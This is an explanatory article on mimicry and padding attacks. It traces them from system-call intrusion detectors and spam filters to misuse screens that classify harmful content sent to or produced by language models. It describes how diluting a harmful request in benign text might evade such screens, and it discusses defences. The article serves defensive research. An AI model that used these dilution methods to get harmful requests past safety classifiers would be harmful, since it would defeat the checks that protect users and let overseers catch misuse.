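# Mimicry attacks and AI misuse screens: testing and hardening classifiers against harmful content diluted in benign text

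## What anomaly detectors and misuse screens do

A misuse screen is a classifier that judges whether the text going into or coming out of an AI model is harmful. Companies that offer large language models, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, run screens alongside them because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. A similar, older tool in computer security, the intrusion detector, monitors a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Attackers found they could get past some intrusion detectors with a mimicry attack, in which they altered or padded an attack so that the detector accepted the activity as normal but the attack kept its effect. The equivalent against a misuse screen would be to surround a harmful request with pages of harmless text.

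### Learning what is normal and learning what is bad

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes two strategies that date from the early years of intrusion detection. An anomaly detector treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Early ones learned ordinary behaviour from past activity and raised an alarm at departures from it. In signature detection, someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and writes a pattern for it, and the detector searches for that pattern.

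An anomaly detector can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to gradually train it to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A signature detector catches known attacks quickly but does poorly on new ones, so its owner has to keep updating it.

Most screens on AI models use the second strategy and learn what is bad. Flagging unusual conversations would work poorly because people constantly ask language models unusual things, nearly all of them harmless. Developers instead train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. Its researchers write rules for allowed and disallowed content, which permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They then have Claude generate many example requests and answers under those rules, and train the classifiers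 on the result.

Unlike a signature, which matches a string no matter how much filler surrounds it, a trained classifier relies on whatever regularities separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. If all the harmful examples were short and harmful from end to end, the classifier may have learned to detect text that is mostly harmful rather than text that contains something harmful, since either rule would fit those examples.

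### The kinds of screen

A guardrail model is a separate language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, some human-annotated and some synthetic. This model has a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies.

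A developer can also skip the training by giving a general-purpose language model the text with a written instruction and parsing its answer. Large models handle unfamiliar material better, but they are expensive to run on everything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service.

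Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind work on the cheap option, the probe. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its internal activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds only its own arithmetic. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score per token. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into a single score for the whole text. The team's probes came close to the accuracy of prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

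The large developers combine these. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both describe a cascade, in which a screen that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious items to one that uses more.

### Where screens stand

The obvious place to screen for misuse is the input, before the model has written anything. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Anthropic help page for its most capable public models, the checks cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the user's message. Something the user never typed can therefore cause a block.

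Screening the output is difficult because chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a screen that waits for the full answer acts too late. One version of Qwen3Guard therefore scores every token as it appears. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines a screen that, at each step, receives the user's request, the answer so far and the newest token, and returns a judgement and an action, either continue or block. The screen can't see later tokens, so it has to judge incomplete text. *SentGuard* (2026) instead works sentence by sentence and releases each chunk of the answer only after checking it. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%.

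Some screens examine more than a single message. An exchange classifier judges an output together with the input that led to it, while other screens examine an account's history. OpenAI may send accounts that reach set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to find attacks that operate across many requests.

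### What happens when a screen fires

When a screen flags a request, the user often still gets an answer. If a biology request trips the screen on a Fable model, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model, and tells the user. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. In its higher-risk areas, OpenAI uses probes to pause the text streaming to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The stream then resumes or stops. The company can also add monitoring to an account, apply stricter blocking, cut off certain capabilities, or suspend or ban the customer.

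These consequences determine how much harm a mistake does. A wrongly paused stream delays someone by a few seconds, while a wrongful ban takes away their access to the service. Anthropic makes the same point about its cascade, explaining that the first stage only escalates and never refuses, so it can flag far more harmless traffic than a screen that refuses everything it flags.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

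A screen's miss rate is the fraction of harmful items that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of benign items that it flags. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Most screens produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the screen flags an item. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Every real setting falls between two extremes that Axelsson notes: flagging everything, which misses nothing, and flagging nothing, which never raises a false alarm.

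Setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues make theirs explicit by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for hard negatives, which are benign examples that closely resemble harmful ones (such as a question about how a famous data breach happened). They weight false alarms in ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are very rare.

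A false-alarm rate also means little without knowing which benign texts it was measured on. In the same tests, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the short hard negatives. A difference between two screens' advertised false-alarm rates may therefore reflect only the benign texts used to test them.

Rarity does more damage than most people expect. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a screen has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Both figures sound respectable. Out of ten million requests 100 are harmful, and the screen catches 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 requests. So there are some 10,090 alarms and 90 of them are real, fewer than one in a hundred. Catching all 100 would barely change that. With *p* for the fraction of requests that are harmful, *m* for the miss rate and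 *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

and when *p* is tiny, *f* decides nearly everything. With the other assumptions unchanged:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10 million requests | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
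| 0.001% | about 100 | roughly 1 in 2 |

One in 100,000 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between products and topics. It is similar to the figure Axelsson used for intrusion detection. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness.

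The same arithmetic limits how sensitive a misuse screen can be. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the example would halve the miss rate, from 10% to 5%, and double the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. The provider would catch five more harmful requests and flag 10,000 more harmless ones, which is surely not worth it for most kinds of harm. Screens in use have little room to lower their thresholds. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. At the assumed rate of harm, that would still mean about 5,000 wrongful refusals for every 100 harmful requests.

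Axelsson's argument needs some adjusting for automatic screens. He worried that a security officer would stop believing the alarms, but an automatic screen has nobody to wear out. Its false alarms instead burden users and take up computing capacity in whatever check comes second. A provider may also decide that some harms justify a very high ratio of false alarms to real ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse there could be catastrophic. Two months later, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise warns customers that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. So a provider can accept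 many false alarms to gain sensitivity for a while, in a narrow area, but will then come under pressure to reverse that choice.

### Dilution

Dilution means adding benign text to lower the harmful share of a text, without changing the harmful passage. The harmful share is the length of the harmful passage divided by the length of the whole text. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 40% of a 250-word message but only about 0.3% of a 32,000-word document. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) calls this ratio the "needle share" and distinguishes it from length. A long text that consists of one harmful passage repeated throughout is not diluted, because it contains no benign text.

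Two other ways of hiding harmful text are easy to confuse with dilution. Rewording or encoding changes the passage so that a reader might not recognise it. Splitting breaks it into pieces that each look benign and leaves the model to reassemble them. Anthropic found that its first classifiers were vulnerable to both, and that such attacks can also make the model less capable. Some lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. A diluted passage stays intact and in plain words, so a person who read it alone would see that it was harmful, and a screen given the same text would presumably flag it. Whether the model still acts on a request surrounded by so much filler is a separate question from whether the screen flags it.

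Dilution can also happen without an attacker. When a programmer gives a model an entire codebase along with a two-line request, the request is a tiny fraction of the text. If that request is harmful, it is as hard for the screen to detect as if someone had diluted it deliberately.

This would have mattered little a few years ago, when the texts were short. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* gives Claude Fable 5's limits as 1 million tokens in and 128,000 out. A harmful 100-token request would make up only 0.01% of a full input. Outputs have also grown, because models that reason before they answer can write thousands of intermediate tokens, any of which may need screening. Yet developers train and test guardrail models almost exclusively on short text, as Chen and colleagues observe. If a screen gives diluted passages low scores, the provider cannot simply lower the threshold to catch them,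 because the screen would also start flagging harmless long documents.

Padding defeats an anomaly detector by making the whole input look normal. Does it also defeat a classifier trained to recognize harmful content, even though that content is still stated plainly? If so, will training the classifier on padded examples prevent this?

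## How mimicry attacks worked against intrusion detectors

Mimicry attacks first targeted detectors that monitor system calls. A system call is a request a program makes to the operating system for something it can't do by itself, such as opening a file, sending data over a network or starting another program. An attacker who takes over a program usually has to make system calls to do lasting damage, so it makes sense to look for attacks in a record of the calls.

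Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions from a program's system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), taking the human immune system as their model. Their detector first learns the program's normal behavior while nobody is attacking the system. It slides a window, typically six calls long, along the list of calls the program makes and stores every distinct sequence. Later it slides the same window along new activity and counts the sequences that are missing from the store. Attacks tend to make calls in an order the program never uses, which produces a cluster of unseen sequences. Stide is a software release of this basic method. pH, by Anil Somayaji and Forrest, runs inside the Linux kernel and slows a program down as its unseen sequences accumulate.

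Both versions record only which call the program made. They ignore the call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open, and whether the call succeeded.

### An example with letters

In this example, each letter stands for a system call, and the window is shortened to three calls. During training the program makes the calls ABECDABC. The detector stores six sequences: ABE, BEC, ECD, CDA, DAB and ABC.

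Suppose an attacker takes over just after the program has called E and C, and can do damage by calling D and later E. The program often makes both calls, but in training E never followed D. If the attacker makes the two calls back to back, the record reads ECDE. The sequence CDE isn't in the store, so the detector counts it.

Suppose instead that the attacker calls A and B between D and E. The record is now ECDABE, which breaks down into ECD, CDA, DAB and ABE, all of which are in the store. The detector therefore counts no mismatches, although the program has never made this full sequence of calls before. As long as A and B don't interfere, the attack does the same damage.

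The choice and order of the filler matter. If B and A were swapped, the record would contain CDB, which is unseen. Inserting harmless letters at random would probably raise the count, because most random combinations are missing from the store. The filler works by changing which letters stand next to the harmful ones, which makes this different from dilution.

A longer window would have stopped this attack. With a window of four, the store holds ABEC, BECD, ECDA, CDAB and DABC, but not the attacker's DABE. No filler would work either, because every accepted route from D ends before it reaches E. But the longer window would also raise a false alarm the first time the program produced DABE legitimately. A detector that matches past behavior more exactly needs more training before it stops flagging harmless new sequences.

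### The argument in general form

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes evasion using two sets of call sequences. *A* contains every sequence that raises no alarm, and *M* contains every sequence that achieves what the attacker wants. The attacker can evade the detector exactly when the two sets share a sequence (*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅). In the example, *M* contains every sequence with a D somewhere before an E, and ECDABE is in both sets.

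Put like that it is close to a tautology. It becomes useful because one can compute the answer. With a window of six, whether the detector accepts the next call depends only on the previous five, so a finite-state machine (a list of states with rules for moving between them) describes *A* completely. *M* has a similar description. If the harmful calls are *M*₁ to *M*ₙ and *N* is the set of calls that have no effect on the attack, then *M* consists of everything that fits the pattern

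*N*\* *M*₁ *N*\* *M*₂ *N*\* … *M*ₙ *N*\*

where *N*\* means any number of such calls, including none. A standard algorithm combines the two machines and either finds a sequence that fits both or establishes that none exists. In Wagner and Soto's tests this took less than a second. A defender can run the same search before deploying the detector, which is arguably the most valuable thing in the paper.

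How likely the two sets are to overlap depends mostly on *N*. If only a few calls were harmless to the attack, the attacker could seldom find the right filler. Wagner and Soto went through the Linux system calls and found that nearly all of them could serve as filler, with a few exceptions such as the call that ends the program. For instance, a program can make a call that fails. The failed call changes nothing, but the detector records it exactly as it records a successful one. The attacker can therefore draw filler from almost anything in the normal profile, and a program that does many different things in normal running has a large profile that allows many call sequences.

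The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **The attacker knows how the detector works.** Wagner and Soto consider this unavoidable for any popular product, since its code will leak.
- **The attacker roughly knows the normal profile.** System software behaves much the same on any two machines with the same version and settings, so an attacker can train a copy. The copy can be incomplete, because the attacker only needs some of the sequences that the real detector accepts.
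- **The attacker gets in silently.** Many break-ins work by corrupting a program's memory, which redirects the program without a system call of its own. A detector that monitors calls would then have nothing to record until the attacker starts to act.

Wagner and Soto did not test the second assumption, and later measurements cast doubt on the third.

### The experiment on pH

They chose pH because it was the only detector of its kind whose source code they could get. They trained it for two days on an FTP server, a program for transferring files, while the server handled hundreds of large downloads. Then they picked an existing attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the attack in its original form.

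The search found no padded version of the attack that the detector would accept. The attack used three calls that could not appear in any accepted sequence, and padding couldn't remove them. Wagner and Soto therefore rewrote the attack by hand to do something about as harmful without those calls. After a few hours of trying variations, they had a sequence with no unseen windows. Eight of its about 135 calls, or about 6%, carried out the attack.

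The experiment in this influential paper was limited, as its authors acknowledged. They never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a machine protected by pH. Instead, they checked it with stide, which is stricter than pH, and stide accepted it. They tried only one attack on one program in one configuration. They thought the experiment showed that the risk exists but not how large it is.

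The first search failed because padding alone did not evade the detector. The attacker also had to settle for a different attack, which was possible only because several attacks could do similar damage. An attacker's options depend on the goal. Someone who wants control of a server can get it in many ways, while someone who wants the answer to one specific question has fewer options.

### Checking the arguments

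The obvious response was to check the system call arguments that earlier detectors had ignored. The detector in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, learns what normal arguments look like for each program and each type of call. It models their length, mix of characters and structure, among other features, and combines the results into a probability that the call is anomalous. It scores each call separately and does not use the order of calls.

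In Forrest's method, a harmful call shares its windows with neighbouring calls, so an attacker can pad it with calls that make those windows familiar. If the detector scores each call separately, padding with innocent calls doesn't change the harmful call's score.

Mutz and colleagues' length check even turns padding against the attacker. From training it takes the average length *μ* of an argument and the variance *σ*². An argument of length *l*, longer than average, then gets the value

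*σ*² / (*l* − *μ*)²

which is an upper limit on the probability of so large a deviation. Say the average is 20 characters and the variance 25. An argument of 120 characters gets 25 / 100², or 0.0025. If the attacker pads it to 220 characters, the value drops to about 0.0006, which is more suspicious. Longer is always worse. The check can afford this because file names are short in normal use. A screen for a language model could not treat length this way, since so many legitimate inputs are long.

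Mutz and colleagues tested the detector with an attack on the same FTP software that Wagner and Soto had used. The detector flagged 86 calls. Most came from the attack repeating itself while it searched for settings that work, but the attack could not succeed without at least one of them. Mutz and colleagues argue that inserting extra calls between the attack's own would not have hidden any of the 86. That follows from the detector's design and is hard to dispute, but they ran only the undisguised attack. They also concede that an attacker who imitates normal arguments might get through, and they suggest running an argument detector alongside a sequence detector so that the attacker has to get past both.

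### Checking where the call came from

Other researchers built detectors that also used information about the state of the program. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) surveys this work. One detector linked each call to the address of the instruction that made it. Another recorded the chain of functions that the program was executing. To get past checks like these, the attacker's code has to issue a familiar call and also make it appear to come from the right place in the original program. This is difficult, but researchers showed that it could be done.

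Another group of detectors analysed the program's code instead of learning. They worked out every path the program could legitimately take and raised an alarm at anything else. Because they permitted whatever the code permitted, they rarely flagged innocent behaviour. But they also permitted attacks that misused code already in the program, such as a badly designed feature or a hidden back door.

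Inoue and Somayaji think that the field sacrificed too much to defend against mimicry. Each added feature multiplies the number of combinations a detector could encounter, so the detector needs more training or raises more false alarms. Detectors derived from program code avoid the false alarms but miss whole classes of attack. Of the attacks in Forrest's original tests, only one could reasonably have used mimicry. The rest exploited flaws in the programs' existing features. If that mix was typical, redesigning a detector to stop mimicry would have addressed only a minority of attacks.

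Somayaji co-wrote pH, so he had a stake in the argument, and the false-alarm half of it is weaker than it looks. On a standard collection of attack data from 1999, Mutz and colleagues' argument detector found all 25 attacks with 39 false alarms, while their run of Forrest's method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. This is only one dataset, and Mutz and colleagues were testing their own detector, but the result does suggest that resistance to padding need not increase false alarms when the detector's extra information really separates attacks from normal use. The point about coverage seems harder to answer, because the value of a defence against padding depends on the share of attackers who would otherwise pad.

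### The break-in can give the attack away

Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker could take control of a program without being detected, which turned out to favor the attacker. During the preamble, the phase before the attacker gains control, the program runs its own code on unusual input and may make unusual system calls as a result. The attacker can change what happens after the takeover but has much less influence over the preamble, because changing it requires finding another way to exploit the flaw, or another flaw.

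Later measurements covered attacks on four vulnerable Unix programs under stide and pH. In an attack on an FTP server, the preamble made up 86% of the calls and 73% of the sequences that stide had never seen. Even if everything after the takeover had looked perfectly normal, 3% to 25% of the sequences in each attack would still have been unseen, depending on the program. Automatically generated mimicry attacks reduced the share of sequences unseen by stide only from 22.7% to 19.1% for the FTP attack, but from 60.7% to 20.6% for a network tool attack with a short preamble.

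An attacker could lower these percentages further just by continuing longer after the takeover. The number of unseen windows in the preamble stays the same, but they make up a smaller share of the longer record. This is dilution in the strict sense, and it works because the score is an average over the whole attack.

pH's slowdown doesn't average over the whole attack. It counts the anomalies among the last 128 calls and delays the program by a time that doubles with each one. At the default setting the delay per call is 0.01 × 2ᵏ seconds, where *k* is the count. Ten anomalies cost about ten seconds, twenty cost nearly three hours, and a hundred would freeze the program for longer than the age of the universe. Normal behaviour later on is no help if a dense preamble has already brought the program to a halt. For the attacker, a low average over the whole attack is worthless against a detector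 that reacts to a short bad stretch.

### Detectors that learn from graphs

Detectors of the last decade mostly use provenance graphs, a richer record than a list of calls. A graph's nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its edges are events, such as a program reading a file or contacting an address. A machine-learning model trains on graphs from normal operation and flags departures from them. The graph shows which programs, files and connections interacted, so an analyst can trace a stolen file back to the program that read it.

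Goyal, Han and colleagues used mimicry against these detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). They kept the malicious events and added harmless activity so that the attack's part of the graph resembled patterns in benign graphs. The modified attacks evaded every graph-based detector in the study, including StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, and still achieved the same results, according to *SoK*, a survey of host-based intrusion detection by Heinzl and Nissl (October 2026).

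This works against Unicorn, for example, because the detector compresses a large graph into a single summary and compares it with summaries of normal operation. Enough benign structure around a few malicious events makes the summary look normal. This is much closer to diluting a text than the letter example was, because the malicious part has only a limited share of the summary.

More recent detectors score single nodes or edges instead. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, present ProvFusion, which gives each program, file or connection separate scores for its attributes, its position in the graph and the plausibility of its interactions. Seven small detectors combine these scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags whatever at least four of them consider anomalous. Its developers reran the 2023 attack using the code that Goyal and colleagues had released, with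 between 1,000 and 5,000 added edges:

| Edges added | Malicious entities found | Benign entities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

Yang and colleagues' own figures show that the detector missed two of the 24 malicious entities at the highest level of camouflage, 5,000 inserted edges, although they write that all of them stayed detected. That loss is still small. The clearer effect is on false alarms, which rose from one to 34. Yang and colleagues think the inserted edges created local oddities, which the detector then flagged. If so, some of these alarms would point an analyst towards the attack, even though they count as errors in the table.

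ProvFusion missed 44 of the dataset's 68 malicious entities before anyone added camouflage, so its resistance to mimicry means only that padding took little away from a recall of 35%. An analyst may need only a few of these entities to uncover the whole intrusion, and by that measure ProvFusion does well, detecting 13 of 14 attacks across its six main datasets.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) ties behaviour to identity. Its detector learns a region of typical behaviour for each program name, file name or network port, large enough to hold about 98% of the benign examples. It raises an alarm when something falls outside the region for its own name or behaves more like something else. Benign filler can therefore make an attack easier to detect. File searches are normal for a search tool, but a web server that suddenly performs many of them stands out more than it would without them.

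ProvAgent's developers also replayed the released attack on one dataset and report that detection stayed stable. Without the attack, the detector had found 19 malicious entities in that dataset and flagged 1,941 benign ones. In a second stage, language models investigate the alerts to filter out the false ones.

### Did anyone attack the new detectors?

Both teams replayed a 2023 attack that Goyal and colleagues had designed against older detectors. Neither team tested its detector against an adaptive attacker, who would study ProvFusion or ProvAgent and choose filler to evade it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 attack doesn't directly suit detectors like theirs, and they name adaptive evasion of such detectors as the next challenge. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which this type of mimicry largely failed to affect detectors that score nodes or edges, but that benchmark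 also relied on camouflage at the level of whole subgraphs.

The replays show only that camouflage designed for a detector that summarises a graph doesn't work against one that examines its parts, which is a narrower result than their headings suggest. It agrees with what Mutz and colleagues argued about single calls twenty years earlier. We still don't know whether *A* ∩ *M* is empty for the newer detectors, because nobody in these studies searched it. An attacker who knew that ProvAgent ties behaviour to identity would presumably stop using filler that doesn't fit the identity. It is unknown how many attacks would then remain possible, but there might be very few, since the attack itself also has to fit.

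Heinzl and Nissl reach a similarly guarded verdict. They conclude that neither learned nor rule-based detectors were robust by construction in the settings that researchers have evaluated. For learned graph detectors they rate resistance to manipulation as partial, and they find it documented for only one system, R-CAID, which links each node to the root cause of its activity. Their survey does not put forward any graph detector with a guarantee against a stated class of mimicry attacks. (MirGuard, which trains on deliberately altered graphs, belongs with the training defences discussed later.)

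Rule-based detectors fail in a different way. Heinzl and Nissl cite an analysis that found small changes to a command could evade many public detection rules. The attacker changes the attack itself and doesn't need to add filler. For misuse screens, the closer parallel is rewording harmful content rather than diluting it.

### When mimicry succeeded

The successes had most of the following conditions in common. Some of them carry over to misuse screens better than others.

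1. **The score of a harmful action depended on its surroundings.** Filler worked on windows of calls and on summaries of graphs, because harmful and harmless activity shared a score. It had much less effect where a detector scored each call or node by itself. This condition can hold for a screen as well, depending on how the screen turns a long text into one score, and it is also what made padding worth trying against spam and malware classifiers.

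2. **The detector ignored something that the harm depended on.** Stide and pH recorded the name of a call but not its arguments or its result, so a harmless call and a damaging one could look identical. A screen receives the full wording of a harmful passage. That puts it in a better position, provided that it makes use of what it receives.

3. **Filler was plentiful and cost the attacker nothing.** Nearly any system call could serve. Benign text is just as easy to come by, but it may not be free, since a model given a request buried in unrelated material may fail to act on it.

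4. **Normal behaviour offered a route to everything the attack needed.** Where it didn't, as with the three unreachable calls in the pH experiment, the attacker had to change the attack. An anomaly detector gets this protection from a tight profile of normal use. Screens that learn from examples of harm have no such profile, and they accept any text that doesn't resemble the harmful examples closely enough.

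5. **The attacker knew the detector and could rehearse.** Wagner and Soto had pH's code and its stored sequences, and Goyal and colleagues tailored their camouflage to the type of detector they were attacking. Against a commercial screen an attacker usually has neither code nor training data and must learn from which requests get blocked. Each attempt then risks drawing attention to the account.

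6. **Getting in was quiet, or nobody counted it.** Wagner and Soto left the preamble out, and when later researchers included it, much of the advantage disappeared. Someone who sends text to a language model doesn't have to break in first, so a screen can't count on a noisy preamble to give the attack away.

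## What padding did to spam and malware classifiers

Most spam filters and malware classifiers, like misuse screens, learn from labelled examples of good and bad, so they are a closer precedent than anomaly detectors. Padding also got past them, sometimes with fewer than ten added words. It worked for a different reason than it did against pH, and that reason suggested a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

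### How harmless words cancel a spam score

A linear spam filter stores a weight for every word it knows. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, the weight of a word is

log [ *P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate mail) ]

A word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of log 4, or about +1.4, and a word with the percentages reversed gets about −1.4.

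Suppose the threshold is 3 and a message contains "prize" (+2), "claim" (+1.5) and "winner" (+1). The total is 4.5, so the filter flags it. The spammer then appends "agenda", "invoice" and "Thursday", each with a weight of −0.6. The total drops to 2.7 and the message gets through, with every spam word still in place.

Adding a thousand words with a weight of zero would reduce the three spam words to 0.3% of the message but leave the score at 4.5. Diluting the spam words is therefore not enough to defeat this kind of filter. The attacker has to add words that the filter counts as evidence that the message is legitimate, and has to know or guess which words those are.

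### How many words it took

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how hard that guessing is. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which adjusts all its weights together to separate the two classes. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

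| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | never works | never works |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First ones found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Best ones found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 |

The ranges cover four collections of English text. Random words made the messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Testing the filter helped a lot, but the quick search required about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages and the thorough one more than 60,000.

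The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes without an attack, but adding nine well-chosen words was enough to get spam past it. Some of its accuracy came from giving large weights to telling words, and an attacker can add words with large negative weights to make spam look legitimate. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to which filter would withstand an attack.

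These are estimates from the filters' weights. Lowd and Meek set the threshold so that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, which sounds very aggressive, although some of that 10% was mail that users had mislabelled. When they lowered that rate to 5%, the filters were easier to beat.

Adding whole passages of legitimate text to spam can reduce a filter's accuracy, as adding lists of legitimate words does. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which Webb and colleagues combined spam with portions of legitimate messages. Spam made up either two-thirds or one-third of the result. Four filters that had reached up to 98% accuracy on normal mail fell to between 50% and 75%. With a long-context model, the harmful share of the input can be much smaller than one-third.

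Padding also worked against classifiers outside email. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how researchers evaded the phishing-page classifier then running in Chrome by inserting features it associated with benign pages. Others inserted content into malicious PDF files, cutting the scores that the detector PDFrate gave them from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

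### Retraining on padded mail

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. They padded spam with words from a list of 1,000, retrained the filters on some of it and tested them on the rest. Before retraining, the attacks got 63% to 87% of previously blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and more than 99% past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks.

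These good results don't show a complete repair, because the padding in the test came from the same list as the padding in the training data. Jorgensen and colleagues got similarly good results and warned that they depend on this overlap. A spammer who finds new words can evade the filter again, and Lowd and Meek say they hope the filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists.

In Jorgensen and colleagues' tests, retraining also had a side effect. Once the training spam contained 30 added good words per padded message, good words began to count as evidence of spam. This helps catch padded messages, but legitimate mail uses those words too. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a filter that padding corrupted in this way, so that it leaned towards calling messages spam and its false-alarm rate rose. A screen trained on padded harmful text may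 likewise learn to treat the filler as a sign of harm, so its training data should also include harmless text with the same filler. The later section on training discusses whether modern classifiers learn something more general from padded examples.

### Splitting the message into parts

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that didn't need to have seen the attack. They used multiple-instance learning, in which the label belongs to a bag of items and a bag is bad if at least one of its items is. Here the bag is an email and the items are parts of it. If the model gives part *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being spam, the probability for the whole email is

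1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With a spam part at 0.95 and a filler part at 0.02, this comes to 0.951. An extra part cannot lower the result, because it multiplies the product by a number no greater than one.

Everything then depends on how one splits the email. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways on 36,674 messages, always training on older mail and testing on newer. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam, and adjusted each filter so that 90% of what it flagged really was spam. Recall changed as follows:

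| Filter | No padding | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Split into two halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam had padding, so a filter that missed every padded message and caught the rest would have a recall of about 0.5.

Splitting each email in half and flagging it if either half looked like spam mostly failed. A short block of filler at the end stays in its own half, but a long one spills into the half with the spam and outweighs it. Scattering the filler through the message lowered recall further, to 0.506. The flagging rule was sound, but it can't help when every part is mostly filler. Because the halves grow with the message, an attacker can always add enough filler to outweigh the spam. This supports using parts of fixed length,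 as screens that scan in windows do.

The split that held up sorts words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, regardless of position, so that added good words stay separate from the spam-like ones. Recall still fell to 0.743 when Jorgensen and colleagues added every good word in the filter's vocabulary to all of the spam. In a separate test, they discarded the neutral and legitimate-looking groups, which made the filter immune to padding but capped its recall at 0.757. The two figures are so close that the full attack had probably removed whatever those two groups contributed.

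### Scores that can only rise

If padding works by adding evidence that an input is benign, a classifier could counter it by ignoring such evidence. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for malware. Wagner, one of the coauthors, had attacked pH sixteen years earlier.

Describe a file by a list of features *x*, such as which system libraries it uses and whether it opened at least 32 files. Write *x* ≤ *x*′ if no feature is lower in *x*′ than in *x*. A classifier *f* is monotone if *x* ≤ *x*′ always implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′). Let *τ* be the threshold for flagging, and suppose that adding content can never lower a feature. The guarantee then takes two lines:

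1. Padding turns *x* into some *x*′ with *x* ≤ *x*′, so *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).
2. If the classifier flagged the original, then *τ* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), so it flags the padded version too.

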